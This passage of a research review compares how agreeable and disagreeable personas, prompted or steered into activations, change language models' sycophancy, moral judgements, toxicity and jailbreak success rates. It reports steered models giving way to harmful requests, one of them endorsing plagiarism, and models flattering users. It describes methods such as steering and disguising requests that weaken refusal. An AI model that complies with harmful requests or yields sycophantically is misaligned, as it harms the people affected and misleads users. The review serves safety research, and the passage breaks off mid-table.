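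Another possibility is that an agreeable prompt increases compassion more than deference. But such prompts clearly make models more yielding in some situations. Zakazov and colleagues also had models play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split ten dollars and the other can accept or block the deal. Agreeable models accepted unfair offers more readily, as agreeable people do. In one of Bose's experiments, the agreeable persona granted a peer's costly request every time, while the disagreeable one almost never did.

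In both of those tasks, the character who yields is the one who loses out. In the Milgram story, the person harmed is someone else, and he is screaming. The prompt may therefore increase both deference and compassion, with compassion outweighing deference when the victim is hard to ignore. A simply "good" character might also accept a poor offer and refuse to give a shock, so these results don't rule out the moral-tone reading. Testing a Teacher described as deferential, with no mention of kindness, would help to separate the two explanations. If that Teacher obeyed longer than a neutral one, the reversal would depend on the kind words in the usual prompt.

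The comparison with people is also uneven. Bègue and colleagues measured ordinary differences in adults' self-reported agreeableness, whereas Zakazov and colleagues assigned models the extremes of the trait. Embarrassment may also make it hard for a person who ticks "kind" on a checklist to defy a television host in front of an audience, but it doesn't affect a model writing about an extremely kind character.

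### Obeying an experimenter and obliging a user

Participants in Milgram's study had to defy the person in charge to refuse, whereas a language model that refuses a user's harmful request is usually following its developer's rules. A deferential model may therefore refuse or comply, depending on whether it treats the developer or the user as the authority.

Rebellion, too, can protect or harm the victim, depending on the order. Of about 800 volunteers in Caspar's earlier experiments, 27 disobeyed. Twenty-one refused to hurt the other person, three did the opposite of whatever they were told, and three gave shocks after being told not to. The defiant route resembles the behaviour of those last three. A rebellious model may break the rule that protects the victim, so even solid evidence that rebellious people resist harmful orders would not mean that such a model refuses harmful requests.

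Users also put a different kind of pressure on models than Milgram's experimenter put on volunteers. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the original experiment with 740 participants, of whom 43.6 per cent went to the maximum shock. The experimenter's legitimacy and directiveness affected obedience, as did the participant's distance from the experimenter and closeness to the victim. In the French game show, only two of seven participants obeyed to the end once the host had left the stage. An anonymous user has little of an experimenter's legitimacy, which should make refusal easier for a model. But the victim is usually absent from the conversation, and Milgram's volunteers obeyed more readily when the victim was in another room.

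Experimenters in Milgram-type studies rarely appeal to sympathy. When Caspar asked 70 obedient volunteers for their reasons, 31 mentioned helping science and 31 mentioned respect for authority. A user may ask a model for help as a kindness. Milgram-type experiments hardly test compliance out of sympathy, so a model could refuse an experimenter and still give in to a user with a sad story.

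## Agreeable and disagreeable personas written into the prompt

Most experiments with prompted personas test whether the model judges an action to be wrong, gives way when a user objects, or writes offensive text, rather than whether it complies with harmful requests. Disagreeable personas make worse moral judgements and are more hostile, while agreeable personas usually give way too easily. One research team found both results using the same prompts and models.

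### Moral judgement

In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues gave multiple-choice tests to GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three Llama models. Their prompts set one trait at a time to high, medium or low. They described high agreeableness with adjectives such as "trustful", "moral", "kind" and "cooperative", and low agreeableness with adjectives such as "distrustful", "immoral", "unkind" and "uncooperative".

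The commonsense part of the ETHICS benchmark tests whether a model can tell when someone has done something wrong. With no persona, the five models got 63 to 72 per cent of the answers right. The agreeable prompt changed this by less than 4 points in either direction, but the disagreeable prompt lowered it by 20 to 32 points, to between 38 and 45 per cent. There are two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Scores below that suggest the models could still recognise wrongdoing but answered as a character who approves of it.

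The disagreeable prompt had little effect on general knowledge in most models. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, by less than 2 points each for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4-Maverick. Llama-3-8B, the smallest model, dropped almost 11 points, so part of its decline in moral performance probably reflects a general loss of accuracy.

These falls are weak evidence about disagreeableness in the everyday sense, because the prompt told the models to be extremely immoral and dishonest, so a model that approves of wrongdoing is following instructions. With this prompt, GPT-4.1's score on a psychopathy questionnaire rose from 1.3 to about 4.6 out of 5. A persona that was merely blunt or sceptical might judge actions much as the model normally does. Fitz and colleagues tried different wordings only for conscientiousness, so their results don't show whether a milder disagreeable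 persona would have the same effect.

Fitz and colleagues also built a deliberately dangerous persona that was low in agreeableness, low in conscientiousness and high in neuroticism. It lowered the commonsense score by 26.4 points in GPT-4.1 and 22.0 in Llama-3-70B, while MMLU fell by less than 3 points in each. They conclude that a persona can damage a model's ethics without damaging its competence. In their appendix, however, low agreeableness alone lowered the commonsense score more than the combined persona did in all five models (by 30.1 points in GPT-4.1 and 28.6 in Llama-3-70B). The extra traits may have diluted the effect, since they made "immoral" one of about thirty adjectives instead of one of eleven.

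None of these benchmarks measures refusal. In ETHICS, the model judges what somebody else did, and no user asks for help with it. WMDP is closer in subject because it covers knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, but the model only picks an answer from a list. A lower score would usually count as safer because it indicates that the model knows less about such attacks. Both the disagreeable and agreeable prompts lowered the chemistry score in all five models.

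### Deference

Fitz and colleagues also measured how easily the models backed down when challenged. They asked each model factual questions, told it that its answers were wrong, and counted how often it changed them. The table shows these results beside the same models' moral judgements.

| Test | Model | No persona | High agreeableness | Medium agreeableness | Low agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
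| Moral questions answered correctly (%) | GPT-4.1 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 64.7 | 41.3 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 71.5 | 73.1 | 67.8 | 39.5 |
| | Llama-4-Maverick | 64.9 | 68.5 | 61.5 | 44.7 |
| | Llama-3-70B | 67.0 | 68.6 | 70.4 | 38.4 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 63.0 | 59.6 | 60.7 | 43.0 |
| Answers changed when challenged (%) | GPT-4.1 | 9.5 | 16.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 40.0 | 26.1 | 13.2 |
| | Llama-4-Maverick | 62.5 | 51.1 | 31.6 | 23.9 |
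| | Llama-3-70B | 79.2 | 92.8 | 37.6 | 6.4 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 91.7 | 91.5 | 73.5 | 58.1 |

In every model, the agreeable persona gave way more often than the medium and disagreeable ones, and the disagreeable persona gave way less often than the model with no persona. Some of that firmness may be stubbornness, because changing an answer is sensible when the first one was wrong.

Agreeableness isn't the only trait that affects how often a model gives way. GPT-4.1 changed its answer 81.9 per cent of the time with the combined persona, although low agreeableness alone had lowered the rate to 1.6 per cent. The difference probably comes from low conscientiousness, which alone produced a rate of 98.8 per cent. That prompt described the model as unsure and careless, so it could have changed its answer without being agreeable.

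Fitz and colleagues recommend default prompts that call for high conscientiousness, high openness, and medium agreeableness and extraversion. Their results give some support to the advice on agreeableness. The medium setting made all five models give way less. It also produced the best scores of any agreeableness setting on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Those scores were 3 to 9 points higher than with no persona.

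With no persona, four of the five models scored above 4 out of 5 for agreeableness on a personality questionnaire, so the recommended "medium" setting would make most of them less agreeable than they are by default. The medium setting also lowered the moral commonsense score in four of the five models, by 6.7 points in GPT-4.1. Someone who cared more about moral judgement than about honesty and firmness could reasonably choose a different setting. The published results don't include the full recommended combination.

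Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai tested a different kind of deference in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*. They wrote 275 character descriptions, including a private equity partner who strips factories of assets and a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse. Thirteen small open models rated each character on 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy, which gave the character an agreeableness score. Each model then played every character while a user voiced 4,950 opinions, such as that schools should abolish grades, and asked for agreement. A reply scored 1 if it agreed, 0.5 if it partly agreed or partly disagreed, and 0 if it disagreed.

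In nine of the thirteen models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user significantly more. The correlation was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.868. In that model, agreement rose very consistently with agreeableness, but the rise was small. The more agreeable half of the characters averaged 0.09 for agreement and the less agreeable half averaged 0.01. With no persona, the same model averaged 0.36.

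In all nine models, including Llama, even the more agreeable half of the characters agreed less than the model did with no persona. Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit character anchors a model's behaviour. These results support only part of the obliging explanation. Agreeableness predicts which characters defer more, but giving a model an agreeable character didn't make it more deferential than it was without a persona.

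The other four models did not follow the pattern. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything, whichever character it played. Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B showed weak negative correlations, and GPT-OSS 20B showed a moderate one of −0.475. The difference in GPT-OSS was again small, with averages of 0.395 for the more agreeable half and 0.410 for the less agreeable half. Shah and colleagues suggest that larger models may resist the link between agreeableness and sycophancy. With only one model of that size, it is hard to separate the effect of size from differences in training.

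Agreement is also an imperfect measure of sycophancy, because characters have views of their own. One user in the study suggests that people who discuss their mental health at work are looking for attention. A ruthless executive might sincerely agree, while a therapist might disagree out of conviction. The scoring doesn't compare a character's responses to opposite opinions, which would help distinguish flattery from shared belief.

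Even a perfect measure of sycophancy would not directly measure harmful compliance. Agreeing that schools should abolish grades gives the user no means of hurting anyone, and developers have no reason to train models to refuse such a request. Two of the study's 33 topics, illegal activities and revenge, are closer to harmful compliance, but only 6 per cent of the prompts were about them, and a model could sympathise with a wish for revenge without explaining how to get it.

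For *The Company You Keep* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn items from a personality questionnaire into prompts, written as if by users who describe their own manipulative, self-important or callous behaviour and want approval for it. According to the paper, models usually refuse an explicit request for help with manipulating a colleague but have more trouble in ambiguous cases. A model may therefore approve of behaviour that it would refuse to help with.

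Agreeable models can also yield at their own expense, as they did in the Ultimatum Game. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner. Agreeable personas led all three GPT models tested to cooperate, which raised concerns that others could exploit the models.

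### Hostile language

The clearest evidence against disagreeable personas comes from tests of hostile writing. In *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B with the high and low ends of each of the six HEXACO personality traits. The models continued 1,199 sentence openings from a set that tends to provoke toxic text. An automatic classifier scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to be toxic.

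Averaged over the three models, the score was 20 with no persona, 9 with high agreeableness and 34 with low agreeableness. The order was the same in each model. All three models also gave their most biased answers with the disagreeable persona on a test with questions about two social groups. The questions didn't contain enough information to choose between the groups, so the correct answer was always "unknown".

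This result is close to true by definition, because people low in HEXACO agreeableness are quick to anger and a model playing such a person should write angrier sentences. It doesn't follow that the model would be more willing to help a user commit fraud, and the experiment didn't include any requests for help.

Another HEXACO trait, honesty-humility, shows that toxicity can be a very misleading measure of safety. A persona low in this trait is ready to manipulate people, but its average toxicity score was 14, compared with 20 for models with no persona, because it used flattery. On a second, milder set of sentence openings, the share of continuations with a positive tone rose from 22–35 per cent to 86–94 per cent. Wang and colleagues advise against using this persona to reduce toxicity, because it may agree with users insincerely and lead them into poor decisions.

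By this measure, a friendly letter meant to cheat an elderly neighbour could look safer than a rude refusal to write it.

### Harmful requests

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* comes closest to measuring how a prompted personality affects harmful compliance. The researchers gave seven open models harmful requests, both with no persona and with a prompt for the high end of each Big Five trait. When they made the requests plainly, the attack success rate was zero in every condition, including the one with the agreeable prompt.

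The researchers then disguised the requests using three established methods, which gave 21 combinations of model and method. The attack success rate was lower with the agreeable persona than with no persona in nine combinations, the same in six and higher in six. They conclude that no trait is inherently safe or unsafe, because a persona's effect depends on the model and the attack.

The persona's effect also depends on the wording of the prompt. In Llama-2-13B, one method succeeded on 14 per cent of requests with no persona and on 6 per cent with the original agreeable prompt, which called the model a "moral compass". When the researchers paraphrased this prompt in ten ways, the average rose to 18.4 per cent, which made the agreeable persona look slightly less safe than no persona. It still had the lowest average of the five personas across the paraphrases.

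The experiment had no disagreeable persona, so it can't show whether agreeable or disagreeable personas are more dangerous. It does show why results from the other tests may not carry over to harmful requests. A model that calls a past fraud acceptable in a multiple-choice test is only expressing a character's opinion, and its safety training may have little effect on that answer. But developers do train models to refuse requests to help commit fraud.

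### How much depends on the outcome

The results from Fitz and colleagues give the best evidence that the choice of outcome can reverse which persona looks worse. In all five models, the disagreeable persona made worse moral judgements than the agreeable one but was less likely to change its answers under pressure. The contrast was sharpest in Llama-3-70B, where the disagreeable persona answered 38.4 per cent of the moral questions correctly, compared with 68.6 per cent for the agreeable one. Under pressure, the disagreeable persona changed 6.4 per cent of its factual answers, while the agreeable one changed 92.8 per cent.

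In GPT-OSS 20B, agreeableness correlates negatively with sycophancy, so the outcome measured doesn't fully determine a persona's effect. The baseline matters too. Llama-4-Maverick changed 51.1 per cent of its answers with the agreeable persona, compared with 62.5 per cent with no persona and 31.6 per cent with medium agreeableness. The agreeable persona can therefore look either firmer or weaker than a "neutral" model, depending on which baseline is used.

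Moral judgement and deference could both affect how a model responds to a harmful request. A model that judges fraud acceptable has one less reason to refuse to help with it, so poor moral judgement should matter most when the harm is obvious. Deference should matter more when the user offers an innocent explanation or argues with a refusal. Disagreeable personas would then comply more with blunt requests, and agreeable personas would comply more after persuasion. Even the prediction about blunt requests is uncertain, because the disagreeable prompt includes the adjective "uncooperative", which could itself lead the model to refuse.

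Researchers could test how much the difference between moral judgement and deference matters by giving the same personas three versions of each harmful request. One would state the harmful purpose openly, another would give a false but innocent reason, and the third would repeat the request after a refusal. If the disagreeable persona complied more often with all three, the difference would matter less than the current results suggest.

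A fair comparison must also account for how far each prompt moves the model from its default behavior. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) studied groups of models working together and found that disagreeable prompts had much larger effects than agreeable ones. It attributes this to training that had already made the models cooperative, which left agreeable prompts little to add. Fitz and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the agreeable prompt barely changed moral scores. A disagreeable prompt may therefore have a larger effect partly because it moves the model further, and prompts alone can't make the two shifts equal. Li and colleagues used steering as well as prompts to create personas with high, medium or low levels of each trait.

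## One set of personas, prompted and steered

*Persona Non Grata* is the most direct comparison of agreeable and disagreeable models because Li and colleagues created the same 25 personas with both prompts and steering. With prompts, the disagreeable persona gave more unsafe replies than the agreeable one in all four standard models. With steering, both personas became dangerous in Llama-3.1-8B, and the agreeable one was worse.

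### The experiment

Ten of the personas have one Big Five trait at its high or low extreme and the other four at average levels. Ten more combine extremes of two or three traits. Another four represent narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and a blend of all three, and the last is the neutral baseline.

The researchers drew 380 harmful requests from published safety tests, covering eight areas such as fraud, cybersecurity, violence and manipulation. Each conversation consisted of a single request, so no user argued with a refusal. The four standard models were Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-3-27B and two Qwen3.5 models from Alibaba, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. Two other models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, write out their reasoning before answering.

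Besides prompts and steering, Li and colleagues tried a few-shot method, in which five sample exchanges showed an assistant displaying the trait in everyday matters. For steering, they added a unit-length trait direction at every token in eight layers (layers 8 to 15 in Llama). Llama Guard then labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

The table gives attack success rates for the two personas that differ only in agreeableness.

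| Model | Prompted: high (%) | Prompted: low (%) | Prompted: neutral (%) | Steered: high (%) | Steered: low (%) | Steered: neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 | 11.3 | 3.3 | 72.3 | 45.3 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.0 | 20.8 | 10.7 | 11.5 | 10.7 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 | 40.5 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 5.0 | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.3 | 47.8 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | – |

The main steering experiment left out the neutral persona, and the figure for Llama comes from a later check.

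### What the prompts did

The prompted disagreeable persona gave unsafe replies about three to five times as often as the agreeable one. With the few-shot method, the disagreeable persona also gave more unsafe replies in both Qwen models (27.0 against 11.0 per cent in the smaller model and 34.3 against 10.5 per cent in the larger). In Llama and Gemma, few-shot rates for both personas were below 2 per cent, too low to compare.

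In Llama and Gemma, the agreeable persona was the only one of the 24 to score below the neutral baseline. The difference was about fourteen requests in 380 in Gemma but only about two in Llama, which is best treated as a tie. These results fit the defiant route.

The Qwen results are harder to interpret because every persona, including the agreeable and disagreeable ones, exceeded the baseline. This would happen if any push away from the model's usual character weakened refusal. The highly extraverted persona, which has no obvious reason to help with crimes, scored 11.5 per cent in the smaller Qwen model and 12.0 in the larger, slightly above the agreeable persona. Eagerness to please therefore isn't needed to explain the agreeable persona's extra unsafe replies. A general effect of having a persona can't easily explain the disagreeable persona's rate, which was about four times as high.

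A flaw in the baseline may contribute to that general effect. The neutral prompt describes the model as a helpful AI assistant, whereas the persona prompts describe it as a person with certain traits, so some of the difference may come from dropping the assistant role. This doesn't affect the comparison between high and low agreeableness, since both prompts describe a person.

The wording also limits what "disagreeable" means. The narcissism prompt describes low agreeableness as "cold", "unkind" and "harsh", which suggests someone callous rather than someone sceptical and hard to persuade.

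In Llama and Gemma, low conscientiousness was the most dangerous single trait when prompted. Llama gave unsafe replies 41.4 per cent of the time with that persona, nearly four times its rate with the disagreeable one. In the Qwen models, low agreeableness was slightly worse than low conscientiousness. The prompt for low conscientiousness uses words such as "careless", "negligent" and "impulsive", which describe neglect of duty rather than rebellion. Li and colleagues' results therefore support the part of the defiant explanation that concerns disregard for harm, but their prompts don't test open contempt for rules.

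### What steering did to Llama

Since the two steered pushes are exact opposites, we can split the result into a shift that both directions share and a shift that depends on the direction:

shared shift = (high + low) / 2 − neutral = (72.3 + 45.3) / 2 − 3.8 = 55.0 points

directional shift = (high − low) / 2 = (72.3 − 45.3) / 2 = 13.5 points

The agreeable persona's rate is then 3.8 + 55.0 + 13.5 = 72.3, and the disagreeable persona's is 3.8 + 55.0 − 13.5 = 45.3. The agreeable persona raised the rate 68.5 points above neutral, and the disagreeable persona raised it 41.5 points, about 61 per cent as much.

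Measuring in percentage points slightly distorts the comparison between the shared and directional shifts, because a rate of 3.8 per cent has little room to fall. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of unsafe to safe replies, have no lower limit. On that scale the shared shift is about six times the directional one, rather than four times.

The directional part fits the obliging route, since agreeableness made Llama less safe than disagreeableness did. The larger, shared part fits the idea that any strong push weakens refusal. But Li and colleagues didn't steer with random vectors, and *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports that a random direction raised harmful compliance in the same model only from 11 to 18 per cent. The shared shift may therefore depend on the directions being related to character.

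Weaker steering might better separate the directional shift from the shared shift. If the attack success rate changes smoothly with the steering strength α, the directional shift should shrink roughly in proportion to α and the shared shift in proportion to α². Li and colleagues varied α from 0.25 to 2 in Llama, and the average attack success rate rose from 11.3 to 70.2 per cent. But they tested only five personas this way, and these included neither of the two that differ only in agreeableness.

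Steering made little difference to agreeableness in the other three models. The gap was about three requests out of 380 in Gemma and about two in the larger Qwen model. Li and colleagues conclude that the safety mechanisms in these two models resist this kind of steering.

Another possibility is that the push was too weak. Li and colleagues used vectors of the same length in every model, but activations vary in scale between models. Before rescaling, Zhong and Li's compliant direction had a length of 4.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and 36.7 in an older Qwen model. A vector of length one could therefore push Llama substantially and Qwen only slightly.

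### The angle with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues offer a partial geometric explanation for the results in Llama. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite, so a trait direction with a negative cosine to the refusal direction points partly against refusal.

Averaged over all 17 layers that Li and colleagues measured, conscientiousness opposed refusal more than agreeableness did (−0.16 versus −0.11), but over the eight layers they steered, the two were almost equal. The table compares those eight-layer averages with the results of steering each trait alone in Llama.

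| Trait | Cosine with refusal | Steered high (%) | Steered low (%) | Shared shift (points) | Directional shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.12 | 81.0 | 40.7 | 57.1 | +20.2 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.17 | 77.2 | 29.5 | 49.6 | +23.9 |
| Extraversion | −0.06 | 48.0 | 62.5 | 51.5 | −7.3 |
| Agreeableness | −0.16 | 72.3 | 45.3 | 55.0 | +13.5 |
| Neuroticism | +0.07 | 8.7 | 62.5 | 31.8 | −26.9 |

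The cosine correctly predicts which end of each trait is more dangerous, except for extraversion, but it is much worse at predicting the level of danger. With the agreeableness direction subtracted, Llama gave unsafe replies to 45.3 per cent of requests, about twelve times the neutral rate, even though the cosine implied that this would move the model towards refusal and make it safer than the baseline. Low openness, low conscientiousness, low extraversion and high neuroticism also point towards refusal, but all of them made Llama less safe.

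Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found a closer match between geometry and behaviour in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six other open models towards and away from behaviours such as sycophancy and openness, and calculated the difference in attack success rate between the two. In five of the six models, the cosine between the steering vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85 per cent of the variation in this difference when the attacker also dictated the opening words of the reply.

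That calculation subtracts one end from the other, so it would cancel out any shift common to both. But Li, Fastowski and colleagues also examined each end separately and found that reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect. The large shared shift in Llama-3.1-8B therefore isn't a general feature of steering. One possible reason for the difference is that Li, Fastowski and colleagues steered one layer of each model, whereas the personality experiment steered eight.

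Their results also offer some support for the obliging route, because steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks more successful. A sycophancy vector is closer to eagerness to please than an agreeableness vector is, since agreeableness also includes compassion. But when harmful requests were in plain form, steering any of the behaviours typically changed the rate by less than 15 points.

The steering vectors' overlap with refusal accounts for only part of the increase in attack success in both studies. When Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed the refusal component from their vectors, the average effect on attack success fell by roughly 15 to 25 per cent in the five larger models. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, did the same on Llama-3.1-8B with vectors for behaviours such as power-seeking. Steering had raised the average attack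 success rate from 1.5 to 12.5 per cent, and removing the refusal component lowered it only to 10.8 per cent.

Li and Kasneci then used an optimiser to search for the part of each vector that caused the harm, while preserving the intended change in behaviour. Removing the single direction it found reduced the rate to 2.3 per cent, so nearly all the harm could be separated from the intended behaviour.

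The same procedure would be a good test of the agreeableness vector. If the model began refusing again but stayed warm and trusting, the damage would come from something mixed in with agreeableness. If refusal returned only when the warmth disappeared, the obliging explanation would be much stronger.

The trait directions also overlap. In Llama, agreeableness has a cosine of 0.44 with both conscientiousness and openness, and in the two Qwen models its cosine with conscientiousness is above 0.6. Steering a model towards agreeableness in Li and colleagues' experiment therefore also steers it somewhat towards being organised and dutiful. Frising and Balcells found nearly independent directions in a larger Llama model, but they built them from fictional characters' questionnaire scores instead of pairs of sentences.

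### Combined personas

Four of the combined personas help show what the traits do together. The table uses the traits that Li and colleagues list.

| Persona | Traits | Llama, prompted (%) | Gemma, prompted (%) | Qwen3.5-9B, prompted (%) | Qwen3.5-27B, prompted (%) | Llama, steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious Cooperator | High conscientiousness, high agreeableness | 3.7 | 12.3 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 81.8 |
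| Reckless Antagonist | Low conscientiousness, low agreeableness | 19.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 46.5 | 73.0 |
| Competitive Achiever | High conscientiousness, high extraversion, low agreeableness | 4.0 | 21.7 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 44.8 |
| Calm Authority | High conscientiousness, high agreeableness, low neuroticism | 14.7 | 47.8 | 37.2 | 43.5 | 69.3 |

Li and colleagues focus most on the Conscientious Cooperator, which was among the safest personas in Llama when prompted and the most dangerous when steered. They call this the "prosocial persona paradox". The change occurred in all eight areas of harm. For violence, the rate of harmful compliance rose from 4 per cent with the prompt to 100 per cent with steering, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that steering made the model more compassionate.

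The Reckless Antagonist results make the effect seem less specific to kind personas. Steering for this persona subtracts the two vectors that steering for the Cooperator adds, so the two interventions are exact opposites, yet both made Llama extremely unsafe. The shift common to both was 73.6 points, and the shift that depended on direction was only 4.4, although the high rates left little room for a larger directional shift.

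The size of the push helps to explain these rates. Li and colleagues added one vector of length one for each trait without shortening the total. Since the conscientiousness and agreeableness directions in Llama have a cosine of 0.44, their sum has length

√(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.44) ≈ 1.7

The steering vectors for the Cooperator and the Antagonist were therefore about 1.7 times as long as that of any single-trait persona. The difference between 81.8 per cent for the Cooperator and 72.3 per cent for agreeableness alone combines the effect of adding conscientiousness with the effect of steering more strongly.

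Longer pushes mattered in the smaller Qwen model as well. Steering one trait at a time left both ends of agreeableness and conscientiousness at 8 per cent or below, while combining the two traits raised the Cooperator to 23.5 per cent and the Antagonist to 25.0. This supports the suspicion that the single-trait pushes were too weak there. The combined pushes had almost no effect on Gemma or the larger Qwen model. Those models may be more resistant, or they may need an even stronger push.

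The Competitive Achiever persona is disagreeable but also conscientious and extraverted, which makes it a test of whether a disagreeable persona can be safe. When prompted, it scored close to the neutral baseline in Llama, and in the Qwen models it complied about a quarter as often as the persona that was only disagreeable. Conscientiousness or extraversion seems to have offset most of the effect of low agreeableness in those models, but neither made a difference in Gemma.

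Under steering, the Competitive Achiever is another problem for the geometric explanation. In Llama, conscientiousness and extraversion push against refusal while low agreeableness pushes towards it, and the cosines add up to only −0.07, compared with −0.33 for the Cooperator. The Achiever's vector hardly opposes refusal, yet Llama complied 44.8 per cent of the time. The Achiever also had the highest compliance rate of any steered persona in the smaller Qwen model, at 44.5 per cent.

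Calm Authority was four to six times as dangerous as the Cooperator. This is odd because the two have the same listed traits, except that Calm Authority adds emotional stability, which scored low on its own in every prompted model. The name may have mattered, if the prompt conveyed a sense of authority that isn't in the trait list.

The published list may also contain a mistake. Two other personas, the Calm Manipulator and Psychopathy, have different listed traits but identical steered rates in all four models. The only other pair that matches in every model is Narcissism and Machiavellianism, which received the same vectors by design. So it seems the Calm Manipulator did not receive the traits in the table. If Calm Authority's entry is also wrong, its results are not evidence about agreeable personas.

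### Tone and reasoning

One published example doesn't fit well with the idea that the steered Cooperator complies because it is obliging or too trusting, although its tone is willing. When a user asks how to plagiarise without getting caught, the prompted Cooperator declines in a sentence, while the steered one calls plagiarism vital to academic and professional life and starts a numbered list. The steered reply presents plagiarism itself as good, without flattering the user or assuming that he has innocent reasons.

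Across the steered personas, 56 per cent of Llama's unsafe replies contained no hedging, while 99 per cent of Gemma's included a disclaimer. Confident, uncomplaining help may therefore be due more to how Llama responds to steering than to agreeableness.

When Li and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-R1, one of the two reasoning models, to be agreeable, its reasoning contained on average 0.43 fewer sentences justifying compliance than with the neutral persona, and 0.08 more recognising harm. The careless, unconscientious persona added 0.94 justifying sentences. If the agreeable prompt had led the model to generate excuses for pleasing the user, justifications should have increased. The counts are rough, so differences this small are only suggestive.

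In DeepSeek-R1, the Cooperator gave unsafe replies less often than the unconscientious persona when prompted (6.3 per cent of requests against 21.5), but more often when steered. With a steering coefficient of 4, the rate was 60.0 per cent for the Cooperator, 25.6 per cent for the blend of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and 9.4 per cent for the unconscientious persona. In a smaller check with a coefficient of 1, it was 51.2 per cent for the Cooperator and 33.8 per cent for the unconscientious persona.

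The shared shift that dominates in Llama doesn't explain this. The neutral persona scored 28.8 per cent at the higher strength, and the eight steered personas other than the Cooperator averaged about 17 per cent, so the direction of the push clearly mattered. The neutral score is hard to interpret, though, because a persona that is average on every trait gives no direction to push in.

QwQ, the other reasoning model, averaged 9.3 per cent under steering, and no persona stood out. Both models wrote about 7.7 justifying sentences per reply when steered, so the number of justifications can't explain why DeepSeek-R1 complied more. QwQ more often recalled a rule or reversed an initial move towards helping. Li and colleagues hypothesise that returning to the rules protects a model better than reasoning at length.

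### Controls and flaws

Steering might give different results from prompting simply because it creates a stronger personality. Li and colleagues tested this in Llama by having another model rate how strongly replies to 50 everyday prompts expressed each trait. The steering strength that best matched prompting was the one they had already used. At that strength, the Cooperator still went from 3.8 per cent when prompted to 81.8 per cent when steered, while the unconscientious persona fell from 41.4 to 29.5 per cent.

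This makes it unlikely that an exaggerated personality explains the whole reversal. But the steered and prompted trait ratings matched on average across three personas, and the match was poorest for the Cooperator, whose ratings differed by 0.41 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The difference was about 0.12 for the other two. The check didn't include agreeableness alone. Even with equal ratings on everyday questions, steering may have disturbed the model's internal processing more than the prompts did.

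The reversal is weaker across the full set of personas. In Llama, the correlation between the 24 personas' rankings when prompted and when steered was −0.37 (p = 0.074). In Gemma, it was slightly positive. A persona's safety when prompted therefore does not reliably predict its safety when steered, in either direction.

Another control seems to have failed. To test whether few-shot examples affect safety by themselves, Li and colleagues replaced those for all 25 personas with neutral ones. Without any persona, all 25 sets of results should have been nearly the same, but the set for the unconscientious persona scored 9.1 per cent, while those for the agreeable persona and the Cooperator each scored 0.6 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that even neutral examples carry hints of personality. A simpler explanation is that some persona text remained in the prompts. The main prompted results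 don't depend on this control, but the control can't establish how much of the few-shot method's effect comes from the examples alone.

Llama Guard is a further source of uncertainty. Three people labelled 100 replies and agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this doesn't measure their agreement with Llama Guard. The classifier matched the majority of three automatic judges on 90.5 per cent of 1,500 replies, but it was one of the three. Among replies about violence that it marked unsafe, 38 per cent contained a refusal.

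The classifier's errors could be worse for steered models. In one of Zhong and Li's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, it marked 98 per cent of steered replies unsafe, while a separate judge found almost no harmful information in them. Li and colleagues inspected the Cooperator's unsafe replies and found them coherent and on topic, so that persona's high rate probably reflects real compliance. A measure of usefulness such as StrongREJECT would show whether the agreeable and disagreeable personas' rates do too. The 27-point gap between those two personas could partly reflect differences in how coherently they write.

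The largest of the six models has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial system probably has. Most of the evidence against agreeableness comes from Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the six and one of the oldest. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which customers of closed models don't have. The prompted results are more relevant to a business that gives a commercial chatbot a personality by writing instructions.

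## Steering controls: a compliant direction, random directions and the default persona

Li and colleagues' steering experiment left open whether the trait itself weakened refusal in Llama-3.1-8B or whether almost any vector of the same strength would have done so. Experiments with random vectors suggest that disturbing a model's activations is enough to weaken refusal somewhat, though much less than a vector built to make the model answer every question. None of these experiments compares agreeable, disagreeable and random vectors of equal length.

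### A direction built to produce answers

Zhong and Li steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards a "compliant" persona and gave each model 313 harmful requests. They then repeated the test while erasing either the persona direction or a random direction from the activations. The table shows how they classified the replies.

| Model | Condition | Refusal (%) | Harmful answer (%) | Neither, or "degenerate" (%) |
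|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Not steered | 97.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
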